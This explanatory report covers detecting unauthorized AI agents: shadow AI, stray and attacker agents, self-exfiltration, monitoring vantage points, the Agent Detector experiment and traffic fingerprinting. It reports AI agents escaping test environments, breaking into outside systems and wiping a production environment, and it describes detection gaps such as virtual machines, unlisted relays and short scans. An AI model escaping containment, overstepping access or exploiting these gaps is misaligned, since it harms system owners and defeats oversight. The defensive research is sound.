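# Detecting unauthorized AI agents on networks and infrastructure

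## Unauthorized agents and the places where they can be seen

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a web form, and tools carry them out. An unauthorized agent runs on a computer system, or acts on it, without the system owner's permission. Detecting such agents is a new area of computer security, and most of its methods were developed to catch malware and human intruders or to track software that employees install without asking. Detection also matters for AI safety, because some accounts of how people could lose control of AI assume that a runaway agent could stay hidden.

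### Model and harness

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a practical test for identifying agents on company laptops. The program must reach a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine, and run a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It must also have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell (the program that executes typed commands), the file system or a browser. A chatbot that only answers fails the test. Because a home-made script of a few dozen lines can pass, checking a list of installed products can miss agents.

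Everything in an agent other than the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, writes this as "agent = model + harness". According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness has four necessary parts: the agent loop, an interface to tools, a way of deciding which text the model receives, and controls such as limits and checks.

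An agent's model and harness often run in different places, which matters for detection. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, usually sit in the data centre of a model provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. The harness can run on an ordinary laptop. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, which works on files on a developer's machine but does all its reasoning on Anthropic's servers. Such an agent leaves records in two places, each with a different owner. An operator who downloads published weights and runs them at home leaves only the local records, and the paper puts the traces visible from outside at close to zero.

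### Four kinds of unauthorized agent

An agent can lack permission for different reasons. It helps to distinguish four cases because they differ in who is responsible, whether anyone has a motive to hide, and where the model's weights are.

An employee's unapproved agent is probably the most common. Someone installs a coding assistant, or writes a script that calls a model, to get work done faster, and does not tell the IT department. Security people call software of this sort shadow IT, and shadow AI where a model is involved. Canale and Soulis expect most such users to make no effort to conceal anything, though they may not volunteer it either: they cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. (The survey covers all AI use, much of it plain chatbots.)

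A developer's stray agent is one that an AI company is training, testing or using internally, and that goes where the company did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Mawson, 2026, *AI breaks through to the other side*). In such cases the model's weights stay on the developer's own computers so, provided somebody looks, the developer can read what the agent did and switch it off.

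An attacker's agent does what its operator wants but lacks the victim's permission. The best-known example is a campaign by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, and agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ordinary criminals can do the same. Attackers have a strong motive to hide their agents, and the model weights may be on a provider's servers or on the attacker's own machines.

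A self-exfiltrated model has copied its own weights to computers outside its developer's control and runs there, where the developer can neither read its steps nor stop it. A harness that moved to a rented server but kept calling its developer's model would not count, because the developer could still see every call and refuse the next one. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a self-exfiltrated agent in the real world. Four months later, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) still listed full escape as hypothetical, but noted that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and broken into other people's systems.

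The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Google's incident-response firm, describes a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT that looked for AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine and prompted them to find login tokens, so an employee's agent briefly worked for an attacker. Fully authorized agents can also do damage. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, asked to fix a bug, deleted and rebuilt a production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. People already knew the agent was there and had to notice that its behaviour had gone wrong. This is a different task from discovering an unauthorized agent, although a developer that monitors its own agents has to do both at once.

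"Rogue agent" usually means a stray agent or a self-exfiltrated model, that is, an unauthorized agent whose actions its developer or operator did not intend. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that calling agents "rogue" lets companies avoid blame. In the cases Higgins discusses, OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases, and nothing appears to have restricted them from trying. The objection seems fair as a point about blame, but regardless of what OpenAI restricted, the agents were unauthorized because the owners of the databases had not given permission.

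### Seven places to look

What defenders can find depends on whose telemetry they can read. Telemetry means the records of processes, connections, logins and calls to online services that organisations collect for security monitoring. Agents leave useful records in at least seven places.

| Vantage point | What the records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (a laptop, server or other machine on which programs run) | Running programs, the commands they start, files, settings, and which program opened which connection | Agents that run wholly in the cloud or inside virtual machines; machines the company does not manage |
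| Network | Names looked up, destinations, timing and volume of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic, the program behind it, laptops away from the office, models that run locally |
| Visited website | Requests, the browser identity the visitor claims, pace, clicks | The agent's instructions and what it does elsewhere |
| Attacked organisation | Logins, use of stolen credentials, security alerts, contact with decoy systems | The model behind the attack; the other victims |
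| Cloud provider | Rented machines, bills, load on the chips, traffic volumes | Usually, what the customer's programs are computing |
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and requested tool calls, account by account | Models that other people run; work sent to a rival provider |
| Developer's own monitoring | Transcripts of its agents in training, testing and internal use | Copies of the weights that run elsewhere |

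Network logs and endpoint sensors each leave gaps in detection. Canale and Soulis point out that a network log records a connection to a model provider but not the process that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look identical if both call the same service. An endpoint sensor can identify the process, but only on machines where someone has installed one. Mandiant found intruders favouring equipment that cannot run such a sensor, including routers, VPN appliances and the hosts that run virtual machines.

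Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, and those asked about infrastructure considered outgoing traffic to the addresses of the large model providers the most reliable external signal available. Only a few cloud companies run the strongest models, so an agent that depends on one of them has to send every step of its reasoning there. But thousands of legitimate developer tools now do the same, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that volume alone is weak evidence and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. The signal also fails for a self-exfiltrated model, which runs on its own weights and has no provider to call. Such a model still needs hardware, so the burden of detecting it shifts to cloud providers and to the owners of any machines it has taken over.

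Model providers have the most detailed view because they have the conversation itself. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the whole campaign ran through its service. But Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers have begun to spread one operation over several models, so that each company sees only part of it. They cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and conclude that no single vantage point will be enough. This conclusion is well supported for attackers' agents but less obviously true of a stray agent, because the developer may have a full transcript and the difficulty is reading it.

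Most of the tools in use at these places predate agents:

- Shadow-IT discovery finds applications and online services that staff use without approval.
- Bot detection separates automated visitors to a website from human ones.
- Endpoint telemetry lets analysts catch malware and intruders by what programs do on a machine.
- Traffic fingerprinting identifies the software behind an encrypted connection from patterns such as packet sizes and timing.

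An agent fits each of these jobs imperfectly. It may have no product name to look up, it may visit a website on behalf of a real customer, and on a laptop it mostly does what its user asked, with the user's access rights. Canale and Soulis make this last point against malware detectors, arguing that they should ask whether the company has approved an employee's agent, which can't be determined by watching for malicious behaviour.

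### Why rare agents produce mostly false alarms

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real, and analysts stop reading alerts when precision is too low. Precision depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real.

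Take a company with 10,000 machines, 10 of which harbour a rogue agent, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9.5 of the 10 on average. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 clean machines, which is about 100. Of roughly 109 alerts, fewer than 10 are real, so precision is about 9%. In general, with base rate *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

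Improving recall barely helps, because even a detector that caught all ten agents would still raise the hundred false alarms and have a precision of about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a thousand would reduce the false alarms to ten and raise precision to nearly half. The base rate matters as much. If the detector, with its original error rates, is used to find employees' unapproved agents, and 1,000 of the 10,000 machines have one, it produces 950 true alerts and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. The same tool can therefore work well against shadow AI and be nearly useless against a rare intruder.

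Canale and Soulis write that each false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time and, if the detector shows the user a warning, interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. They think a detector that interrupts every software build would lose its users' trust within a day. Builds could plausibly trigger false alarms because installing a software package opens encrypted connections and runs commands, much as an agent does.

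None of these figures measures detection speed. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, measures the timing of detection separately, because an alarm raised after the harm is useful only for forensics. Two detectors with equal recall can differ greatly in how early they raise the alarm.

### How long ordinary intruders go unnoticed

The standard measure of detection speed for intrusions in general is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the global median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%, typically with a ransom demand. Victims who discovered the intrusion themselves did so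 in about nine days, compared with 25 when an outsider told them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Another security company, Sophos, has a much lower median of three days, according to IT-Online. Part of that sample comes from customers who pay Sophos to watch their systems around the clock, which probably explains some of the gap. Both medians mostly measure human intruders. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Both also cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so they don't show how many were never found or how long those lasted.

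### Signal, recognition, action

"Detected" can mean that a system has recorded a signal, that a person or a program that sorts alerts by urgency has recognised what the signal means, or that someone has acted on it. Dwell time ends at the second of these. Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw a similar line between generating signals and interpreting them. The gap between the two can be long even when no one is hiding anything.

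After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article by McKerchar of Sophos on the company's website, reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had compromised outside organisations' real systems. The earliest dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's own transcripts for about three months or more before anyone recognised it.

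Logs can also be deleted before anyone discovers an intrusion. Mandiant found that intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how such an intrusion began has usually gone by the time the victim learns of it.

The usual obstacle to acting on an alert is the queue of other alerts waiting for review. In intrusions where one criminal group passes its access to another, the median time Mandiant measured between entry and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first alert in such a case often concerns routine malware, which analysts tend to rank low. Mandiant advises treating these minor alerts as urgent. That is sensible for the cases it investigated, which were all real intrusions. But a security team that follows this advice also moves every false alarm of the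 same type to the front of the queue, and at the error rates calculated above, there could be ten false alarms for each real intrusion.

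## Finding unapproved agents on company computers

Employees' unapproved agents should be the easiest kind to find, since the company owns the machines and few employees hide them. To test how much these advantages help a defender in practice, Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program, and ran it against synthetic agents on a laptop. They published both the cases it caught and those it missed.

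### How many agents companies don't know about

Shadow IT is as old as desktop computing. A 107-study review cited by Canale and Soulis concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies have.

The equivalent numbers for agents come mostly from companies that sell tools for finding them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells such tools, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments.

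The 82% of enterprises that "have" unknown agents, according to the alliance's headline, are those that reported finding some. Their discovery processes therefore work at least some of the time, and no survey can count the agents that nobody found. The high confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) distinguishes knowing about most agents, which is enough for daily operations, from being sure that the list is complete.

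Canale and Soulis also cite a claim by Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint. For *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), Snyk scanned about 1.39 million of its customers' code repositories and found about three times as many AI components as AI models. The components included the models themselves, agent frameworks, datasets and databases. The one-third figure therefore holds only if security teams list their models and nothing else, and the published method describes no comparison with any team's actual list.

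Another Snyk scan covered nearly 10,000 developer environments, some belonging to early adopters of its agent-security product. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding tools and 50.8% had at least one MCP server. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting the two. Canale and Soulis quote the article as having found MCP servers outside the central inventory, but Snyk wrote only that they "may be" outside it.

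According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly data breach study covered 602 breached organisations and found that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the share the year before. It also found that 68% of the organisations lacked the governance to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. *Policy Without Control*, from ComplexDiscovery, breaks this down into 35% with no AI policy and 33% still developing one. The 68% figure therefore mostly measures whether companies have finished an AI policy, and a company that has one may still be unable to find an unapproved agent. CrowdStrike, whose sensors run on its customers' machines, counts more than 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million instances of them, but these counts don't separate approved from unapproved software.

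Unlisted agents are evidently common. None of these sources measures what share of all agents the company inventories lack.

Better product lists help, but they still miss home-made scripts. Microsoft Defender, a security suite for company machines, discovers agents on Windows by recognising supported products, and its documentation names 23 of them, from Claude Code to OpenClaw. Defender counts one agent per combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears once.

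### The behavioural twin

Another approach is to watch what programs do instead of checking their names. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. This doesn't set it apart on a developer's machine, where code editors, administrators' scripts and package installers such as `npm install`, which adds JavaScript packages to a project, behave in much the same way.

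Canale and Soulis turn this into a short formal argument. They divide what an observer can see of a running program *p* into behaviour, β(*p*), and identity, ι(*p*). Identity covers every string that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package, a host name or an address range. Behaviour covers everything else: which process started which, whether one of them is a shell, and the number, timing and volume of connections. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when

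β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

If an agent *a* and an ordinary program *b* behave identically, a detector *f* that uses only behaviour must return the same answer for both, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so it either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*. Such a program is easy to make. An agent that sends requests to a model and passes commands to a shell can be changed to send its requests to a public index of software packages instead. It is then an ordinary automation script with the same processes and the same pattern of connections.

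The statement is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. Whether it matters depends on how closely the software that people really run resembles an agent, and on how finely the detector measures. They concede that real agents and real scripts differ in ways a richer detector could use. For example, a model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. Their definition counts both as behaviour. The argument rules out telling twins apart only when the detector relies solely on the structure of processes and connections, as the behavioural rules in their experiment did.

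### What different agents leave on a machine

If behaviour isn't enough, a detector needs some evidence of identity, and how much of that exists depends on the agent. Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows machine into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's file name, location, publisher and digital signature.
- **Runtime:** the command that started it, the programs it started in turn, and the settings it received.
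- **Network:** its open connections and the services at the other end.
- **Installation:** records of installed programs, editor extensions and packages.
- **Configuration:** settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and variables that tell a program where to find a model.
- **History:** the traces Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier, and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

They then divide agents and related software into nine classes and mark where each is usually visible.

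| Class | Examples | Layers with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT desktop app | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime |
| Assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
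| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, self-hosted relays | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap, since Claude Code can run inside an editor and start MCP servers. On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script that behaved the same way left only a connection, a shell, and a Windows record that Python had run. That record is weak evidence of an agent, because Python runs for many other reasons.

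### How Agent Detector links a process to a model

Agent Detector looks for programs that both connect to a model service and run commands. A program that only connects to a model service might be a plain chat client, and one that only runs commands might be any kind of software, but a program that does both is probably an agent. The hard part is confirming the connection to a model service, because Windows lists the process that owns each connection and the numerical address at the other end, but not the name of the service.

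Agent Detector recovers the name in two ways. Before connecting to a service, a program normally looks up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), and Windows keeps recent answers in a cache. Agent Detector searches this cache for the names of known model services and checks whether any of them led to that address. Its catalogue of services has 184 entries, including the large model providers, aggregators that resell many companies' models, and relays that offer a provider's service under another name.

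The match is weaker when the provider uses a content delivery network, because the network's shared servers may use the same address for unrelated websites. The other method doesn't need the cache. A few providers, including Anthropic, publish dedicated address ranges, so a connection to one of these ranges is enough to identify the provider.

The detector's most important rule reports a probable agent when a process connects to a model and has started a shell or script interpreter, either directly or through a program it started. Other rules look for variables that point to an unknown relay, for ports and software libraries typical of local models, and for MCP servers. The detector also matches processes, installed programs, settings folders and execution history against signatures of 39 known tools. It ignores browser connections, leaving web chatbots to the company's web filter.

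Each finding has a level (active, recently used, installed, or left over from a removed program) and a confidence. A connection to a dedicated range by itself gives medium confidence. A match through the DNS cache gives only low confidence until the detector also finds a shell.

In production the program would run two minutes after each login and then every hour. A scan takes about 154 milliseconds, and it never reads prompts or file contents. Agent Detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking anything, because Canale and Soulis expect blocking would push people towards personal devices, where the company sees even less.

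### The experiment

The test bench had 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents on their own, and 9 benign workloads. Each ran for about half a minute. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set on one workstation, five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. Most of the agents kept a shell open and sent it harmless commands. They also called a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, so the service refused each request. The other agents included one using a local model, one driving a browser, and one that connected only intermittently. Three of the benign workloads were identical to agents in the set, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a script that had inherited a setting pointing to a model service.

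Three simple detectors served as baselines. The signature list flags a process whose file name matches a known AI tool. The interpreter rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendant processes. The any-process rule applies the same test to every process. The table counts a case as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

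| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature list | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 | 69% |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 1 | 71% |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed the agent with a local model, which opened no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the laptop's real software, the any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. The signature list found the real AI tools on the machine but could not detect agents without a product name.

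Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, for three reasons. First, it caught two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. Second, every scan came within seconds of an agent's start, when the evidence was freshest. Third, they had used the bench to correct the program. An early version raised a false alarm on the script with the inherited setting, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers sit behind a delivery network, because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. Those five cases could then show only that the fixes worked, which leaves eight agents and eight benign workloads as a fair test.

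The scoring was also generous, because any process that communicates with a model counted as a detected agent. The intermittent agent qualified on that evidence alone, as did one of the three components, a script that calls a model but has no tools. Canale and Soulis leave the components out of the precision figure because a company would want to know about them anyway. For someone who wants to find only agents, the three components are false alarms, and precision falls to 12 out of 15, or 80%.

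Nine benign workloads are also far too few to establish a false-positive rate. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 28% would still pass nine independent cases without an alarm about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, which is low enough to keep false alarms from far outnumbering detections of rare agents, would take about 3,000 benign cases with no alarms. Canale and Soulis propose a silent trial on a real fleet of laptops for this reason.

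The signatures need constant upkeep. For example, another Copilot product had begun to use the same settings folder as a GitHub Copilot command-line tool, so the program reported leftovers of that tool even though it was not on the laptop.

It can be hard to tell which agent a process belongs to. In an early run of the experiment, Agent Detector assigned a test agent's MCP server to the AI coding agent that was running the experiment. This was correct, since the coding agent had indirectly started the server. Canale and Soulis had to launch every test case separately to break the link.

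### How long an agent stays visible

When a provider uses a content delivery network, Agent Detector loses its evidence for attributing a connection to that provider once the DNS answer expires. Canale and Soulis ran an agent for each of four such providers, kept its connection open, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. They repeated the test three times. All twelve connections stayed open throughout, but Agent Detector could not attribute any of them after 295 seconds. For Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, attribution lasted between two and five minutes. OpenAI's DNS answers expire within one minute, and its connection was attributable for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another, and not at all in the third.

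An hourly scan usually misses such short windows. If an agent holds one connection for an hour and the scan runs at a random moment, a five-minute window gives a 5/60, or about 8%, chance of attributing the connection. With OpenAI's one-minute limit, the chance is below 2%. Connections are easier to attribute when agents close idle ones, because each new connection usually requires a new lookup. When the test agents behaved this way, the detector attributed 25 of the 31 connections it had a chance to see.

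A scan can also miss an agent that is idle at that moment. One test agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds, closed its connection five seconds after each call, and started a brief shell for each command. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The detector reported the agent in 15 scans, a rate of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54). It caught the connection and a shell together in only 4 scans. If the service had been behind a delivery network, the detector would have needed both, and the rate would have been around one in ten.

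Repeated scans ought to make up for this. If each scan independently sees the agent with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* scans sees it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.375, the chance of detecting the agent at least once is 76% after three scans and 96% after seven. A working day of hourly scans would almost certainly expose an agent that kept up this pattern all day. Because *p* is uncertain, the number of scans needed to reach 95% ranges from 4 at the top of the confidence interval to 12 at the bottom. If *p* were 0.1, it would take 29.

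The formula fails if the scans are not independent, as happened in the main experiment. Agent Detector caught the intermittent agent in three of the five ordinary runs but in none of the administrator runs, even though administrator rights let a detector see more. The difference was due to timing, because the agent called at regular intervals and the scans came at nearly the same moments in every run. Across fifteen runs, the detector caught the agent whenever its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, just before the agent closed its connection, and missed it whenever the scan began later.

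The same could happen in production, because an hour is a whole number of ten-second cycles. If both schedules kept perfect time, every hourly scan would occur at the same point in the agent's cycle. Either every scan would detect the agent or none would, so the chance of detection over a day would stay at 38%. This is an extreme case because real clocks drift, but a company can easily avoid the problem by scanning at random times. Scans may also be dependent because of the user's schedule. If the user is in meetings all afternoon, every scan that afternoon will miss the agent.

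Some agents stay hidden however many scans are run. Agent Detector missed an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows. It also missed one that reached its model through a relay that was not in the catalogue and that no setting revealed. A third agent went undetected because it ran for only five seconds between scans, and Canale and Soulis note that many home-made scripts work this way.

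Containers, which package a program with its own isolated environment, may hide agents less well than this suggests. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, an advisory from DTEX, which sells monitoring software, reports that the company's sensor could not record activity inside a container. But the programs that set up and managed the container ran outside it and left clear records. An agent installed directly on the machine sometimes left fewer records, because it ran as one long-lived process that seldom started a shell. Agent Detector's main rule depends on detecting a shell, so it would also have trouble with such an agent. DTEX also found that its broader search rules produced more false alarms.

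Continuous recording would close some of these gaps. Sysmon, a free Microsoft logging tool, can record each new process, each connection, and each DNS lookup together with the process that made it. A rule could then flag any process that looks up a model service and later starts a shell, even if the name is no longer in the cache. Canale and Soulis describe this option but did not test it. It would require collecting and storing far more data than an hourly scan does.

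### When unapproved tools multiply

Canale and Soulis think that finding agents is urgent because agents can create more shadow IT. In their model of the older kind, *A*ₜ employees use unapproved tools in month *t*. Each adopts κ new tools a month, and a share δ of the existing stock *S*ₜ disappears, because the company retires it or people abandon it:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*S*ₜ + κ*A*ₜ

Once all *N* employees have joined in, the stock levels off at κ*N*/δ. Agents change two things. Their users create scripts, automations and MCP servers at a much higher rate ρ. A share φ of the resulting stock *X*ₜ also consists of agents, each of which creates σ further items a month with no human involved:

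*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock still levels off at ρ*N*/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger, unapproved tools multiply faster than they disappear, and the stock grows exponentially even if no new employee joins in.

In an example with invented values, Canale and Soulis show that raising monthly retirement from 5% to 15% stops exponential growth and stabilizes the stock at 10 items per employee, still ten times the level without agents. Those values imply that σφ is 0.10, so with retirement at 5%, the stock would eventually grow by 5% a month and double about every 14 months.

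The model predicts explosive growth above the threshold because it assumes that all the rates stay constant however large the stock becomes. In a real company, computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks would slow that growth. A bigger problem is that nobody seems to have measured σ. Canale and Soulis cite a rise in the share of MCP tool use that changes something in the world, from 27% to 65% in little more than a year, but acknowledge that this shows only that agents are acting more, not that they are creating other agents. They don't claim that any company is above the threshold. The model is most useful as a list of what to measure, starting with σ.

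A single retirement rate also hides the difference between tools a company can detect and tools it can't. The company can deliberately retire only the tools it finds. Tools the detector cannot see, such as those in virtual machines, disappear only when people abandon them. That hidden part of the stock could be above the threshold while the visible part shrinks, and the company's figures would show steady improvement.

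### Agents that nobody installed

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector for well-meaning employees. Their list of actors also includes people who deliberately hide an agent, but they say that software on a laptop cannot stop a determined user with administrator rights. An attacker's agent or a stray one is a different problem, because no employee chose it and it has reason to stay off any list.

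The twin argument applies unchanged to such an agent, but an agent that nobody installed leaves less evidence. It has no installer or settings folder, so, like the home-made script in the experiment, it is visible through little more than its connection and its shell. If it calls a known provider, Agent Detector has a fair chance of detecting it, within the time limits above. A self-exfiltrated model running on a rented server, with its harness on an employee's laptop, would resemble the test agent behind an unknown relay, which the detector missed.

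Here too, an approval check can miss the misuse of approved tools. If a company had approved the AI tools that the password stealer QUIETVAULT misused on its computers, Agent Detector would list them as approved and show no notice.

Malware detectors find little wrong with an employee's agent, but an intruder's agent may steal passwords or move to other machines. Rules written for human intruders can detect those actions without identifying the software as an agent.

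The notice could also be more useful than its designers intended, because someone who learns of a tool they never installed has good reason to call the security team. But it needs a person at the screen, and a server has no one there. The recorded acknowledgement also proves only that some program ran under the user's identity. Canale and Soulis also recommend an alert when a machine sends no scan report for more than a day. A gap that long would be worth investigating whatever the cause.

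If an agent calls an unlisted service and does nothing overtly malicious, the only remaining clues are subtler ones that the experiment left out, such as the timing pattern of a model's answers. Observing this pattern doesn't require a list of services, but it does require a sensor that monitors the traffic itself.

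## Recognising agents in encrypted network traffic

A sensor on a company's network can record traffic from every machine behind it, including machines with no detector installed. It can't read most of that traffic, because programs usually encrypt it with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). But patterns such as packet size and timing remain visible, and they carry information about the model or agent behind the traffic. A classifier could be trained on these patterns to predict whether a program is an agent, which agent it is, what it is doing, or whether it is allowed. Researchers have mostly tested which agent or model is running and what it is doing. For finding an unauthorized agent, it matters more whether a program is an agent at all and whether it is allowed.

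### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses a network in packets. TLS hides the contents of a packet but not its size, direction, timing or destination address. An observer can often learn the name of the website or service too, because many programs send it unencrypted when they look up the address and again in the first message of the connection.

An agent's working cycle affects the pattern of its encrypted traffic. The harness sends the model a request, receives the answer as a stream of small pieces, runs the tool the model asked for, and sends the result back in another request. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded Claude Code answering a question with a DeepSeek model and matched the packets to the agent's log. A burst of traffic appeared near the start of each step, and the mix of traffic in it depended on the tool. During a web search, most of the traffic went to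 the model provider, because the provider's servers run the search for Claude Code. When the agent fetched a specific page, the recording also showed DNS lookups and a download from the site.

The method was first used on chatbots. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used the lengths of encrypted tokens (words or parts of words) to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%. *Whisper Leak* (2025) extended the method to infer the topics of prompts from packet sizes and timing.

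### What the opening message identifies

Before encryption starts, the program opening a connection sends a readable message called the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. JA3, a fingerprint that Salesforce researchers introduced in 2017, condenses these lists, which differ between programs, into a short code that analysts can compare with the codes of known programs. The code depends on the order of the items in the lists. *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a post by Bocharov and Martinetti on the blog of the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that Google's Chrome began shuffling part of that order in early 2023, so the same browser produced a new code with each connection. JA4, released later that year, sorts the lists first so that shuffling them doesn't change the code.

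Both fingerprints can identify the software that opened the connection, but often they identify only the library it used. A program written in Go, Python or Java will probably share its JA4 with other programs in the same language, according to APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), a blog post that introduced the method. For example, Addigy, a legitimate program for managing Apple devices, has the same JA4 as the attack tool Sliver, so an analyst needs the server's reply to tell them apart.

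The same problem arises with agents written in Python. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) simulated an agent's tool calls with a Python script. The JA3 fingerprint showed that the traffic came from a program and not a browser, but a database of malicious fingerprints had no entry for it. Such a result can be useful on a server that should run only a mail system, where any Python program would be suspicious, but it means little on a developer's laptop, where Python programs are common. Bocharov and Martinetti also warn that fingerprints change frequently and that software can fake them.

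### From packets to a label

To learn more than the name of a library, a classifier has to use the traffic that follows the opening message. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built one called AgentPrint, which works as follows:

1. Record the packets of one session and reduce each packet *i* to its arrival time *t*ᵢ, direction *d*ᵢ and size *s*ᵢ.
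2. Divide the session into 1,800 time windows of equal length.
3. For each window *j* and direction *d*, count the packets, *N*(*j*, *d*), and add up their sizes, *B*(*j*, *d*) = Σ *s*ᵢ.
4. Pass the resulting 7,200 numbers to a neural network that has already trained on sessions with known labels.
5. Choose the label to which the network assigns the highest probability.

Packet counts mainly reflect the agent's sequence of steps, including pauses while a tool runs. Byte totals depend more on what the agent sends and receives, since an image is much larger than a paragraph of text.

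Other classifiers use different measurements and learning methods, but they also need labelled examples. Someone has to run each agent many times and record its traffic before a classifier can recognise it.

### Identifying the agent or its model

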